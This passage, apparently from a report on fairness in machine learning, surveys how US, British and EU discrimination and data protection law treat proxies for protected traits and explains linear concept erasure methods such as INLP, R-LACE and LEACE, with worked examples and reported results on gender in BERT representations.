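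The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a rule published on 22 April, removed that test, effective 21 July. Under the new official commentary, neutral criteria break the law only if they "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and someone designed or applied them with the intention of helping or harming people on that basis. A probe could help to show that criteria function as proxies, but it could not establish the intention. A credit-card company whose representation almost perfectly reveals race therefore complies with the rule unless someone designed or used it with that intention.

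The Bureau's argument rests on the statutes' wording. Title VII covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers, and the Fair Housing Act covers conduct that would "otherwise make unavailable" a home. Both phrases refer to effects. ECOA forbids only discrimination by lenders "on the basis of" the listed traits.

Opponents reasonably reply that the Fair Housing Act's section on mortgage lending contains no such phrase either, but the Supreme Court said in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB answers that the section includes an exemption for property appraisers, which would be pointless if Congress had not expected disparate impact claims, but the Bureau concedes in a footnote that Congress added the exemption long after it wrote the section. Opponents also cite a 1976 Senate report on ECOA, which mentioned *Griggs* and left courts free to look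 at the effects of lenders' practices. The Bureau considers the report too weak to outweigh the text.

Two groups of plaintiffs are asking courts to set the rule aside. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor, the rule is in force because they never asked the judge to suspend it, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. The dispute will probably reach the Supreme Court, according to the blog, and the conservative majority may well side with the Bureau. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second suit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed on 29 October.

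Until a court rules, the same representation can be subject to different federal tests depending on the credit product. A bank that uses it to approve home-equity loans still faces disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. If the bank uses it for credit cards, a customer who wants to sue over disparate impact has to rely on state law or persuade a court that the Bureau has misread ECOA.

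### Other federal rules and the states

The credit rule carries out an executive order of April 2025 that directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. Agencies had the most freedom to do this under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money. The Supreme Court had held in *Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination, so claims about effects depended on the agencies' own regulations.

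The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations in December 2025. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reported that the Transportation Department announced the same step in June 2026. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported the Education Department's repeal in July. The Federal Trade Commission also retreated from disparate impact in August.

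The process is less advanced in housing, where the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed in January to delete its disparate impact rule under the Fair Housing Act and leave the matter to the courts. In August, HUD (2026) proposed similar cuts to its Title VI regulations and still described the January plan as a proposal. Deleting the housing rule would not overturn *Inclusive Communities*.

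An agency cannot repeal Title VII's test either, because Congress put it in the statute, but an agency can decline to enforce the test. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints under Title VII, began closing disparate impact complaints in September 2025. That leaves workers to bring their own cases, as Mobley did.

| Field | Federal statute | Disparate impact claims in late 2026 |
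|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Title VII | Available under the statute, mainly through private suits |
| Housing and home loans | Fair Housing Act | Available under *Inclusive Communities*; HUD proposes to delete its own rule |
| Other credit | ECOA | Excluded by the CFPB's rule, which two lawsuits challenge |
| Federally funded programmes | Title VI | No private suits since 2001; several agencies have repealed their rules |

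State law has become more important as a result. On 17 September, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states issued their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). They maintain that civil rights laws still cover unjustified discriminatory effects as well as intentional discrimination, and that neither the President nor an agency can rewrite a statute. According to NCLC, New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that state law covers disparate impact, and Maryland amended its fair housing law in May to cover discriminatory effects.

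A few states have also begun to address proxies explicitly in their laws. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic or category closely correlated with a protected trait. Of the American definitions discussed here, this is the closest to a test of what a probe can recover. An employer breaks the law when it uses an automated system or selection criterion, including a proxy, that discriminates against someone, but having a proxy is not an offence in itself.

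Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using artificial intelligence in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using one named feature, zip codes, as a proxy for protected classes. Deleting the zip code field may not satisfy the second ban, because an embedding of the whole résumé can still encode where someone lives.

Under Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' use of outside consumer data, an insurer discriminates unfairly if it uses data that correlate with a protected trait and the result for people with that trait is worse than the data's reasonable correlation with insurance practice, such as expected losses, would explain. This test resembles conditional erasure because it allows the part of a gap between groups that the legitimate outcome explains and forbids the excess. However, it applies to what happens to customers rather than to what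 the representation reveals, which is the concern of conditional leakage.

### What a probe can contribute to a case

None of these tests makes liability depend on whether a probe can recover a trait from a model's inputs. Across the cases above, a criterion's AUROC does not rise with its legal risk. Each AUROC below assumes a probe that sees only that criterion.

| Criterion | AUROC | Legal result |
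|---|---|---|
| Veteran status (*Feeney*) | About 0.74 for sex | Upheld, because the state had no discriminatory purpose |
| Job qualification (running example) | 0.65 for sex | Lawful if the job needs it and no better alternative exists |
| High-school diploma (*Griggs*) | 0.61 for race | Unlawful, because it was unrelated to the jobs |
| Penalty for attending a women's college | 0.51 for sex | Probably disparate treatment |

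The comparison is a little unfair because the cases arose under different laws, but a company that judged legal compliance by a maximum AUROC would keep the women's college penalty and remove the job qualification.

Recoverability can still be evidence in a disparate treatment case because it shows that the model could have used the trait. The CFPB regards a lender's question about marital status as direct evidence that the lender may have considered it. A representation that encodes marital status without anyone having asked for it is weaker evidence, at least until the lender runs a probe and sees the result. Industry commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that statistical imbalances alone cannot prove disparate treatment, but it declined and left the question to the courts.

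A low score, if it holds up against nonlinear probes, helps the defence more than a high score helps the plaintiff, because the plaintiff also needs evidence that the model used the trait, such as the kind of swap test that Isley and colleagues ran. Even with a low score, the employer would still have to answer for decisions by any human who saw the original résumés.

In a disparate impact case, the probe adds little at the first step, because anyone with the hiring records can count how many men and women got the job. It is more useful later, when the plaintiff needs to show a less discriminatory alternative. If an employer builds an eraser, finds that it narrows the gap without reducing performance and then leaves it unused, it has produced much of the evidence the plaintiff needs. That risk can discourage testing, but California's regulations encourage it by treating an employer's anti-bias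 testing, its quality and the employer's response to the results as relevant to both the claim and the defence. An employer there that never tested may have to explain why.

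## How British and European law treats proxies

In Britain and the European Union, an employer that uses a model can be liable for direct discrimination even if nobody designed the model to discriminate. Direct discrimination resembles American disparate treatment, but courts do not require a discriminatory purpose, and a good reason is usually no defence.

An employer accused of indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, can justify its rule by showing that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Giving the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017), Lady Hale explained that the ban on direct discrimination aims at equal treatment, while the ban on indirect discrimination aims at equal results unless there is a good reason for the difference.

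Accuracy can therefore be a defence to a claim of indirect discrimination, but rarely to one of direct discrimination. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that insurers could not set premiums by sex, although sex helps to predict insurance claims, as Weerts and colleagues note. The main exception is age, because British and EU law allow employers to justify direct age discrimination.

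In the running example, hiring only qualified applicants is at most indirect discrimination, and the employer can defend it by showing that the job needs the qualification. If a court held that the qualification was inseparable from sex, the claim would become direct discrimination, and the employer could no longer use that defence.

### Exact correspondence in British law

The leading British case is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). The council let people swim free once they reached pensionable age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she swam free and he paid 75p. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim because it looked at the council's reason for the policy. The House of Lords asked instead whether he would have received the same treatment as his wife but for his sex, and he won.

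Lady Hale later described pensionable age as a proxy for sex because it "exactly corresponds" with sex. But pensionable status matched sex only among swimmers aged 60 to 64, where every man paid and no woman did. Women under 60 also paid, and men aged 65 or over also swam free. If 10% of the swimmers of each sex were aged 60 to 64 and 20% were older, a probe given only pensionable status would have an AUROC of 0.55 for sex.

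Weerts and colleagues explain that, under the British test, everyone whom the criterion disadvantages must have the attribute, but the criterion need not disadvantage everyone who has it. The qualification in the running example fails this test because only 350 of the 550 unqualified applicants, or 64%, are women.

In *Essop*, the criterion was less closely tied to the protected characteristics. The Home Office required staff to pass a Core Skills Assessment before promotion to certain grades. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over passed at 37.4% of the rate of younger ones. Nobody knew the reason for these gaps, but the Court of Appeal held that the claimants had to prove it. The UK Supreme Court disagreed and held that they had to show that the test put their group and themselves at a disadvantage, and that they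 could use statistics to establish the group's disadvantage.

Someone challenging an embedding model may therefore be able to bring a claim of indirect discrimination without knowing what the model has learned. The employer could reply that the applicant failed for an unrelated reason, such as missing the test, or that the practice was justified. Lady Hale added that if every minority candidate had failed, the case would have been closer to direct discrimination, because the test would have been a proxy for race.

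### "Inextricably linked" in EU law

The EU's Court of Justice asks whether a criterion is inextricably linked to the attribute. In *Dekker* (1990), it held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, even though most women are not pregnant at any given time. In *Maruko* (2008), it accepted that a benefit reserved for married couples could directly discriminate by sexual orientation where same-sex couples were not allowed to marry.

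The Court does not always require a proxy to match a protected group exactly. *WABE* (2021) concerned employers' bans on religious, political and philosophical signs at work. The Court held that a ban on all visible signs was not direct discrimination, because anyone may have a religion or belief. A ban on large, conspicuous signs could be, because some religions require a head covering. Weerts and colleagues point out that this ruling goes beyond the British test, since people also wear large signs for political reasons.

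But a strong correlation may not be enough. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender had asked a customer born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity. The Court held that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin, because a country may have several ethnic groups and ethnicity depends on many factors.

A decision can also be based on a protected attribute even when the proxy matches that attribute only loosely. *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned an electricity company that had put the meters in a mainly Roma district six or seven metres up on pylons, where residents could not easily read them. The company said this prevented tampering. The claimant, Anelia Nikolova, ran a shop in the district and was not Roma. According to Cox (2015), a lawyer at an organisation that took part in the case, the practice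 was direct discrimination if the company had chosen districts because of their Roma population. Otherwise, the company had to justify it by comparison with all its other urban districts, including those with little tampering.

Accounts of the second part of the ruling differ slightly. Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity* describes the practice as unjustifiable even if the company had acted only for safety. The European Court of Justice (2015) said in its press summary only that the practice "seems" disproportionate, and it left the final decision to the Bulgarian court. The company agreed to lower the meters before that court ruled.

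| Case | Criterion | Fit with the attribute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *James* | Pensionable age | Exact among people aged 60 to 64 | Direct discrimination |
| *Dekker* | Pregnancy | Only women are affected | Direct discrimination |
| *WABE* | Wearing large signs of belief | Close but not exact | May be direct discrimination |
| *Jyske Finans* | Country of birth | Too loose | Not direct discrimination |
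| *CHEZ* | Living in a mainly Roma district | Loose | Direct if ethnicity was the reason; otherwise needs justification |
| *Essop* | Passing a skills test | Loose | Indirect unless justified |

### Capacity and use

Weerts and colleagues propose a two-step test for algorithms. A claimant would first show proxy capacity, meaning that the model contains one or more criteria inextricably linked to the protected attribute, and then proxy use, meaning that the model applied those criteria in a way that led to worse treatment.

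The courts have never said how strong the link between a proxy and a protected attribute must be. Weerts and colleagues think the cases make most sense if the link must be deterministic, meaning that the criterion would not have applied to the person but for the attribute. Mr James would have reached pensionable age but for his sex, whereas someone from a postcode where 80% of residents share her ethnicity cannot say with the same certainty that she would live elsewhere but for her ethnicity.

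They demonstrate the first step on the Adult dataset, which contains records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. One column gives each person's relationship to the head of the household. Its mutual information with sex is only 0.271, on a scale where 1 means the two columns are interchangeable. Yet of the 19,716 people listed as "husband", 19,715 are men, and 2,328 of the 2,331 listed as "wife" are women. The overall score is low because other categories, such as "not in family", contain many people of both sexes. An auditor looking for direct discrimination therefore has to examine individual categories and subgroups as well as the average.

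A feature that perfectly matches a protected attribute in the data may still not count as a proxy in law. All 23 people in the dataset who were born in Laos are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but 23 is a small number, and *Jyske Finans* suggests that a court would not infer ethnicity from birthplace alone. "Husband" is a stronger proxy because the word itself refers to a man.

For the second step, the proxy must have had a significant influence on the decision, though it need not be the only or main cause. It isn't enough that the attribute was part of the background. In the British case *B v A*, a manager dismissed a woman after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that she would have kept her job if she had not been a woman, but the tribunal held that he had dismissed her because the relationship broke down.

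The simplest check for use is a swap test, which is easy for a word such as "women's" on a résumé but much harder for writing style, because nobody knows exactly how the same application would read in the style of the other sex. Weerts and colleagues intend their framework to raise warnings about a model. They say that passing it does not certify a model as lawful, since it leaves out cases like *CHEZ*, where a decision-maker acted because of the attribute without using an inseparable proxy.

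### What erasure does to each step

Erasure acts on a model's ability to use proxies. If X is fully independent of Z, a model that sees only X has no proxy to use, and a claim of this kind should fail. Linear guardedness gives much weaker protection, because it requires only that the groups have the same mean vector.

Suppose one coordinate is +1 for ten women from one women's college, −1 for ten women from another, and 0 for everyone else. Its average is zero among both men and women, so it contains nothing for a linear eraser to remove. A model that lowers the score of anyone with a +1 disadvantages ten applicants, all of them women because the college admits no men. The link between the criterion and sex is as close as it was in *James*. The model might also raise the scores of the ten women with a −1, but this would not help the employer, because each claimant can complain about her own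 treatment.

An employer that aims for zero conditional leakage leaves some capacity to predict sex. In the running example, the remaining AUROC of 0.65 comes entirely from the qualification, which is not inextricably linked to sex. Erasing the names should therefore reduce the risk of a direct discrimination claim. The women could still bring an indirect claim, because the employer would hire them at half the rate of men. Britain's Equality Act now lets people outside the group claim if they suffer the same disadvantage, so an unqualified man might be able to join them.

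Evidence that a protected attribute was used has to come from the decisions, and a swap test like the one Isley and colleagues ran could matter early in a British case. Under the Equality Act, if a court could infer discrimination from the facts in the absence of another explanation, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. A probe score alone would probably not shift the burden of proof to the employer, but a gap in a swap test might.

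### Combinations that a model learns

An embedding rarely has a single column that reveals an attribute as plainly as "husband" reveals sex, but a combination of features can fit the attribute just as closely. Weerts and colleagues imagine a boys' school that began to admit girls in a particular year. Neither attendance nor age is an exact proxy for sex, but everyone who attended and is above a certain age is male. They call such combinations complex proxies and expect courts to accept at least some of them.

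Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, define an exact proxy as a feature that corresponds exactly with the protected attribute. They conclude that deleting the attribute from the data does not avoid liability in Britain if the model uses such a feature. This reasoning does not seem to require that a human chose the feature or could name it. If a model learns a combination of features that only women satisfy and marks people down for it, a court that follows *James* should find direct discrimination, because the council in that case was liable even though it did not wish to disadvantage men.

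A claimant would struggle to prove that the fit is exact. With 1,000 applicants and 1,000 coordinates, some weighted sum will almost always separate the men from the women perfectly, even if every coordinate is random noise. The claimant would have to show that the same weighted sum also separates men from women in a new group of people, and preferably explain why, as one can with the school.

The British test also deals awkwardly with proxies that match a protected characteristic almost exactly. The linear probe that Isley and colleagues fitted to admissions files had an AUROC of 0.996 for gender. A model that penalised applicants according to such a probe would penalise nearly all the women but also a few men, and the employer could argue that the correspondence was not exact. The claim would then be one of indirect discrimination, which can be justified. Weerts and colleagues observe that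 the test works well for rules built on an openly discriminatory policy, such as unequal pension ages, and less well for links that arise from social conditions. *WABE* gives EU courts more room to treat a near-exact proxy as direct discrimination.

### Parity among people with the same qualifications

Sargeant and Magnusson also discuss a statistical standard that allows for legitimate differences. If L stands for a person's legitimate features and p̂ for the model's predicted probability of the outcome, conditional statistical parity requires

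E[p̂ | L, Z] = E[p̂ | L]

Among people with the same legitimate features, the average prediction must be the same for every group. A model that predicted the running example's true success rates, 80% for qualified and 40% for unqualified applicants, would meet this standard, even though its average prediction would be 64% for men and 52% for women. Ordinary statistical parity would require those two averages to be equal.

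Zero conditional leakage guarantees conditional parity when the only legitimate feature is the task label W. If X reveals nothing about sex beyond what W reveals, nothing calculated from X can differ systematically between men and women with the same W. The reverse is not true, because a model may ignore information about sex that X contains.

Sargeant and Magnusson argue that British law often recognises real differences between people, so a simple comparison of groups is a poor guide to what is unlawful. They also warn that a model only estimates those differences. They propose a standard called conditional estimation parity, which accounts for errors in the estimates and for the process that really produced the outcomes.

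Conditional parity does not settle either kind of claim. The qualification itself may put women at a disadvantage, in which case the employer has to justify requiring it. Parity also compares only averages, so if the ten women with a +1 and the ten with a −1 are equally qualified, the penalty for one college can cancel out the bonus for the other. The model would then pass even though it treated ten women worse for attending a women's college.

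### When a vector counts as sensitive data

Data protection law comes closer than discrimination law to regulating a representation's capacity to reveal protected attributes. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing data that reveal certain traits unless an exemption applies, whether or not anyone uses the data to discriminate. These traits include racial or ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age, so an embedding that reveals only sex or age is not sensitive data under Article 9.

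The Court of Justice has interpreted the article broadly. *OT* (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published declarations of interests online, including the names of spouses and partners. The Court held that such names are sensitive because a reader can deduce someone's sexual orientation from them. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), it held that a record of visits to certain websites can be sensitive even if the inference from it is wrong and the company does not want to draw it. When a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court held that an online order for pharmacy-only medicine is health data, even though the buyer may have ordered it for someone else.

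These rulings suggest that linear erasure does not necessarily take a vector outside Article 9. If the two coordinates in the earlier example revealed ethnicity instead of sex, the vector would pass any linear test, but anyone could learn each person's ethnicity by multiplying the two numbers. It would be strange for the law to cover deducing a trait from a partner's name but not deducing it by multiplication. The vector is also hard to divide into sensitive and ordinary parts, like the mixed data in *Meta Platforms*.

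The argument is weaker when a nonlinear probe does only somewhat better than chance. If the two groups in the running example were ethnic groups, a list of who held the qualification would predict ethnicity with an AUROC of 0.65, but hardly anyone would call the list sensitive. There must be some threshold of accuracy, but the Court has not set one. It might also matter that an ordinary reader can draw the inferences in these cases, while drawing them from a vector requires a trained probe and labelled examples. That distinction would not help an employer that has just fitted an eraser, because it already has the labels.

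A leaked draft of the European Commission's "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU data law, would have limited most of Article 9 to data that reveal a trait directly. That change would probably have put many embeddings outside the article, but the Commission dropped it from the proposal it published in November 2025.

Britain kept the GDPR's list after leaving the EU, but all three rulings came later and do not bind its courts. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has traditionally been more cautious. Under its guidance, an inference is sensitive if it is reasonably certain, or if an organisation deliberately draws it to treat people differently.

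The classification has mattered more in Britain since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which relaxed the rules on important decisions made without meaningful human involvement but kept strict limits on decisions based on sensitive data. The ICO revised its draft guidance in March 2026 to reflect the changes (Singh, 2026, *Updated guidance on automated decision-making, including profiling*). An employer whose model rejects applicants automatically therefore has another reason to check whether its vectors reveal ethnicity or health.

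### The British equality regulator

The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces the Equality Act, has been paying more attention to proxies. In September 2024 it added examples of proxy data to the data protection guidance for public bodies that it had written with the ICO and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

The EHRC's work in 2026 concerns the tools LinkedIn offers employers for targeting job advertisements. The ODI's *Data Ethics Professionals #16*, a notice for a talk by the EHRC's AI compliance lead, Claire Lesko, explains that advertisers can choose an audience by current employer, education or group membership. These attributes look neutral but can act as hidden proxies, steering women towards care and administrative jobs and men towards better-paid technical ones. The EHRC sees a risk of indirect discrimination and has made recommendations to advertising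 platforms. The talk also covers lessons from the LinkedIn case about transparency, ways of reporting problems and fairness testing.

By contrast, an employer that aims a job advertisement at men because most of its previous recruits were men is likely to be discriminating directly, according to *Targeted online advertising*, a guide from the REC, a British recruitment trade body. Some neutral-looking choices may also be direct discrimination. If an employer hid an advertisement from members of a LinkedIn group that only women can join, everyone it excluded for that reason would be a woman, and *James* would apply.

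In the European Economic Area, LinkedIn no longer lets advertisers target people by the names of the LinkedIn groups they belong to. Those names can reveal traits such as race, sexuality and political opinions. EUbusiness reports that LinkedIn made the change after campaigners complained under the Digital Services Act, which bans online advertising based on profiling with sensitive data.

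## How linear erasure works

A linear eraser computes each coordinate of the new vector as a fixed weighted sum of the old coordinates, plus a constant. This restriction makes the eraser quick to fit and lets researchers prove what can still be learned from the edited vectors. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the best understood of these methods. It builds on several years of work on gender in language models.

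### From word vectors to LEACE

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied a set of word vectors trained on Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gave roughly the same vector as subtracting "homemaker" from "computer programmer". To find a gender direction, they took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", computed the difference within each pair, and used principal component analysis to find the single direction that accounted for most of the variation in those differences. If g is a vector of length one in that direction, they replaced the vector v of each word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", with

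v − (v · g) g

This operation, called a projection, removes the part of v that lies along g and leaves the rest unchanged. But *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that projection mostly hid the gender bias, which could still be recovered from the distances between the supposedly neutral words.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which learns the directions to remove instead of relying on hand-picked ones. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict Z, projects out the direction given by the classifier's weights, and repeats with a new classifier on the edited vectors until no linear classifier does better than guessing. On another set of word vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-leaning and female-leaning words from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds brought it down to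 54.4%, whereas removing ten hand-picked directions left it at 80.7%.

Each round removes one dimension, and the researchers used 300 rounds to remove gender from BERT's vectors for biographies. They concluded that gender occupied dozens to hundreds of directions, which is wrong, at least for the information a linear classifier can use.

*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) treats erasure as a minimax game. One player chooses a linear predictor of Z to minimize the prediction loss, while the other chooses a projection, limited to removing k directions, to maximize it. Projections are awkward to search through because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. The method, R-LACE, therefore searches a larger set that includes all such averages, alternating small steps for each player. In practice, the result is close to a true projection.

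The two methods were compared on web biographies labelled with each person's gender and profession. BERT's vectors were first compressed to 300 dimensions, so 100 rounds of INLP removed a third of those dimensions.

| Eraser | Accuracy at predicting gender | Accuracy at predicting profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% |
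| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| Always guessing the commonest answer | 53.5% | 30.0% |

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) projected out a single direction, the difference between the two groups' mean vectors. This protected word vectors from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, which removed about a hundred directions, and it changed fewer of the words' nearest neighbours. *LEACE* explained why this works by proving that a linear predictor can exploit only a difference in means.

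### Why equal means are enough

A linear predictor gives each person a score b + w · x, where x is the person's vector, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A loss is a penalty for inaccurate scores. It is convex if its graph never curves downwards, as with squared error and the log loss used in logistic regression. X is linearly guarded against Z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of Z from X has a lower expected loss than the best constant score.

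Suppose Z is 1 for men and 0 for women. Let p be the share of men, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean vectors of men and women. The proof that guardedness, equal means and zero covariance are equivalent has three steps.

1. **Zero covariance means equal means.** The covariance between X and Z works out as p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀). Since p(1 − p) is positive whenever both groups contain someone, the covariance is zero exactly when the two means are equal.

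2. **Equal means give guardedness.** The average score in a group is b + w · (the group's mean vector), so if the means are equal, men and women have the same average score. For a convex loss, the average penalty over a spread of scores is never less than the penalty at their average, a fact called Jensen's inequality. Giving everyone the average score therefore cannot increase the loss in either group. But a predictor that gives everyone the same score is a constant guess, so no linear predictor beats the best one.

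3. **Guardedness gives zero covariance.** If no linear predictor beats a constant guess for any convex loss, none does so for log loss, where the best constant guess is a probability of p for everyone. Start from that guess, with all the weights at zero, and increase the weight on one feature slightly. The loss then changes at a rate equal to minus the covariance between that feature and Z. If the covariance were not zero, a small change of weight in the right direction would lower the loss, and a linear predictor would beat the constant guess after all.

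With more than two groups, the same argument works with a separate 0-or-1 variable for each group.

### The formula

An eraser that multiplies every vector by a matrix A also multiplies the covariance with Z by A. If c is the list of covariances between the features and Z, the eraser therefore achieves guardedness exactly when Ac = 0. Many matrices satisfy this condition, including the useless one that turns every vector into zeros. LEACE chooses the one that changes the vectors least. If μ is the overall mean vector and Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, it replaces x with

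r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

where P is the projection onto the direction Σ^(−1/2) c. Reading the formula from right to left gives three steps:

- **Whitening.** Subtract the mean and multiply by Σ^(−1/2). This stretches or squeezes the cloud of data points until it has a variance of one in every direction and no two coordinates are correlated.
- **Projecting.** In these new coordinates, the two groups' means differ only along Σ^(−1/2) c. P picks out the part of each vector that lies along that direction.
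- **Unwhitening.** Multiply by Σ^(1/2) to convert that part back into the original units, then subtract it from x.

If some features duplicate others, Σ has no inverse and a pseudoinverse takes its place. With two groups, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − c · [cᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)] / [cᵀ Σ⁻¹ c]

The first bracketed quantity is what the best least-squares predictor of Z adds to its baseline guess for that person. LEACE moves each vector parallel to the line between the two group means until this quantity is zero. This removes only one dimension for two groups, and at most four for five racial groups.

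This is the smallest edit because it changes each coordinate as little as possible. Each new coordinate must be a weighted sum of the old features that is uncorrelated with Z, and it should be as close as possible to the old coordinate in average squared distance. Finding it is a regression problem, and the solution is a perpendicular projection in which "perpendicular" means "uncorrelated". After whitening, this matches the ordinary geometric meaning of "perpendicular", so an ordinary perpendicular projection solves the problem for every coordinate at once. Because each new coordinate is as close as it can be to the old one, LEACE stays optimal even if some coordinates matter more than others.

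Earlier methods used perpendicular projections in the original coordinates because these move each vector to the nearest point in the remaining subspace. But guardedness only determines which direction the eraser must remove, so LEACE also optimizes the subspace where the edited vectors end up.

Fitting the eraser requires labels for Z, because c is a covariance with Z. The fitted formula contains only x and fixed numbers, so applying it requires no labels. For example, an employer could fit the eraser on past applicants who had stated their sex, then apply it to new applicants without asking theirs.

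If the employer knew everyone's sex, a variant called Oracle LEACE could make an even smaller edit by shifting all the men by one fixed amount and all the women by another, so that both groups have the same mean. But it would give different vectors to a man and a woman with identical records, which is hard to reconcile with a ban on treating individuals differently because of sex.

### A two-feature example

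Suppose a representation has two features, an applicant's experience (x₁) and test score (x₂), both centred so that their averages are zero. The covariance matrix is

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

so each feature has a variance of 2, and applicants with more experience tend to have higher scores. The covariances with sex are c = (0.25, 0). If half the applicants are men, this means that men average one unit more experience than women, while test scores do not differ.

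The new first feature must be some weighted sum a·x₁ + b·x₂. Its covariance with sex is 0.25a, so a has to be zero. Of the remaining candidates, all multiples of x₂, the closest to x₁ is the regression prediction. The slope is the covariance divided by the variance of x₂, or 1/2. The test score is already uncorrelated with sex, so it can stay as it is. The eraser therefore maps

(x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂)

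The three-step formula gives the same answer. For an applicant at (2, 1), whitening gives about (1.37, 0.37). Removing the part along the erased direction leaves about (0.18, 0.68), and unwhitening turns this into (0.5, 1). The best linear predictor of sex relies on 2x₁ − x₂, which is now zero for everyone.

Erasure keeps only the part of the first feature that the test score predicts. Two women with the same score but very different experience end up with identical vectors, although their difference in experience has nothing to do with sex.

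The same numbers show how the older methods fall short. The table assumes that INLP uses a least-squares classifier.

| Eraser | New vector | Average squared edit | Distance between group means |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (x₁, x₂) | 0 | 1 |
| INLP, one round | ((x₁ + 2x₂)/5, (2x₁ + 4x₂)/5) | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| Projecting out the mean difference | (0, x₂) | 2 | 0 |
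| LEACE | (x₂/2, x₂) | 1.5 | 0 |

INLP needs to remove the direction in which the means differ, here (1, 0), but it removes the direction of the classifier's weights, (2, −1). The first round therefore leaves some of the signal, and the second destroys everything. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that INLP has this weakness in linear regression generally, which helps explain why it needed so many rounds on real data.

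Even the smallest edit can remove all the information in a representation. The cleanest representation in the running example was a single number, 1 for qualified applicants and 0 for the rest. It has only one dimension, so LEACE would give all 1,000 applicants the same value, 0.45. Variants such as SPLINCE and task-conditional LEACE change the constraint to keep more information about W.

### Gender in biographies

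*LEACE* (2023) ran its main fairness test on the same biographies as the R-LACE experiment. It took a vector for each biography from BERT's last layer and erased gender from it. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance. R-LACE nearly matched this result with a similarly small edit, but LEACE was about a hundred times faster.

They also tested a classifier that predicts each person's profession. For each profession, they measured the gap between the shares of women and men in it whom the classifier identified correctly, then took the root mean square of the gaps across professions.

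| | Before erasure | After erasure | After erasure, classifier refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at predicting profession | 79.3% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| Gap between women and men | 0.198 | 0.084 | 0.158 |

Erasure lowered the correlation between the gap in each profession and the share of women working in it from 0.867 to 0.392. These are good results for a loss of two percentage points in accuracy. However, refitting the profession classifier to the erased vectors (last column) recovered some accuracy and reversed about two-thirds of the improvement in the gap. Most people who erase an attribute will train a new model on the result, so the refitted gap of 0.158 is probably more realistic.

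### Erasing at every layer

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces new vectors. Erasing an attribute at one layer may not be enough, because the layers are nonlinear and a later one could rebuild the attribute from traces that no linear predictor can find. Concept scrubbing therefore applies LEACE at every layer.

Editing one layer changes the vectors that all later layers receive, so erasers fitted separately on the unedited model may fail when they run together. Concept scrubbing therefore fits the erasers in layer order. It fits an eraser at the first layer, edits the vectors there, passes them to the second layer, fits the next eraser on that layer's output, and continues through the last layer.

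INLP is too destructive for removing protected attributes that are entangled with legitimate features. In one test on BERT, the target was part of speech, with 18 categories such as noun and verb. Twenty rounds of INLP at a single layer removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict part of speech above chance. LEACE brought the classifier down to chance by removing 17 dimensions.

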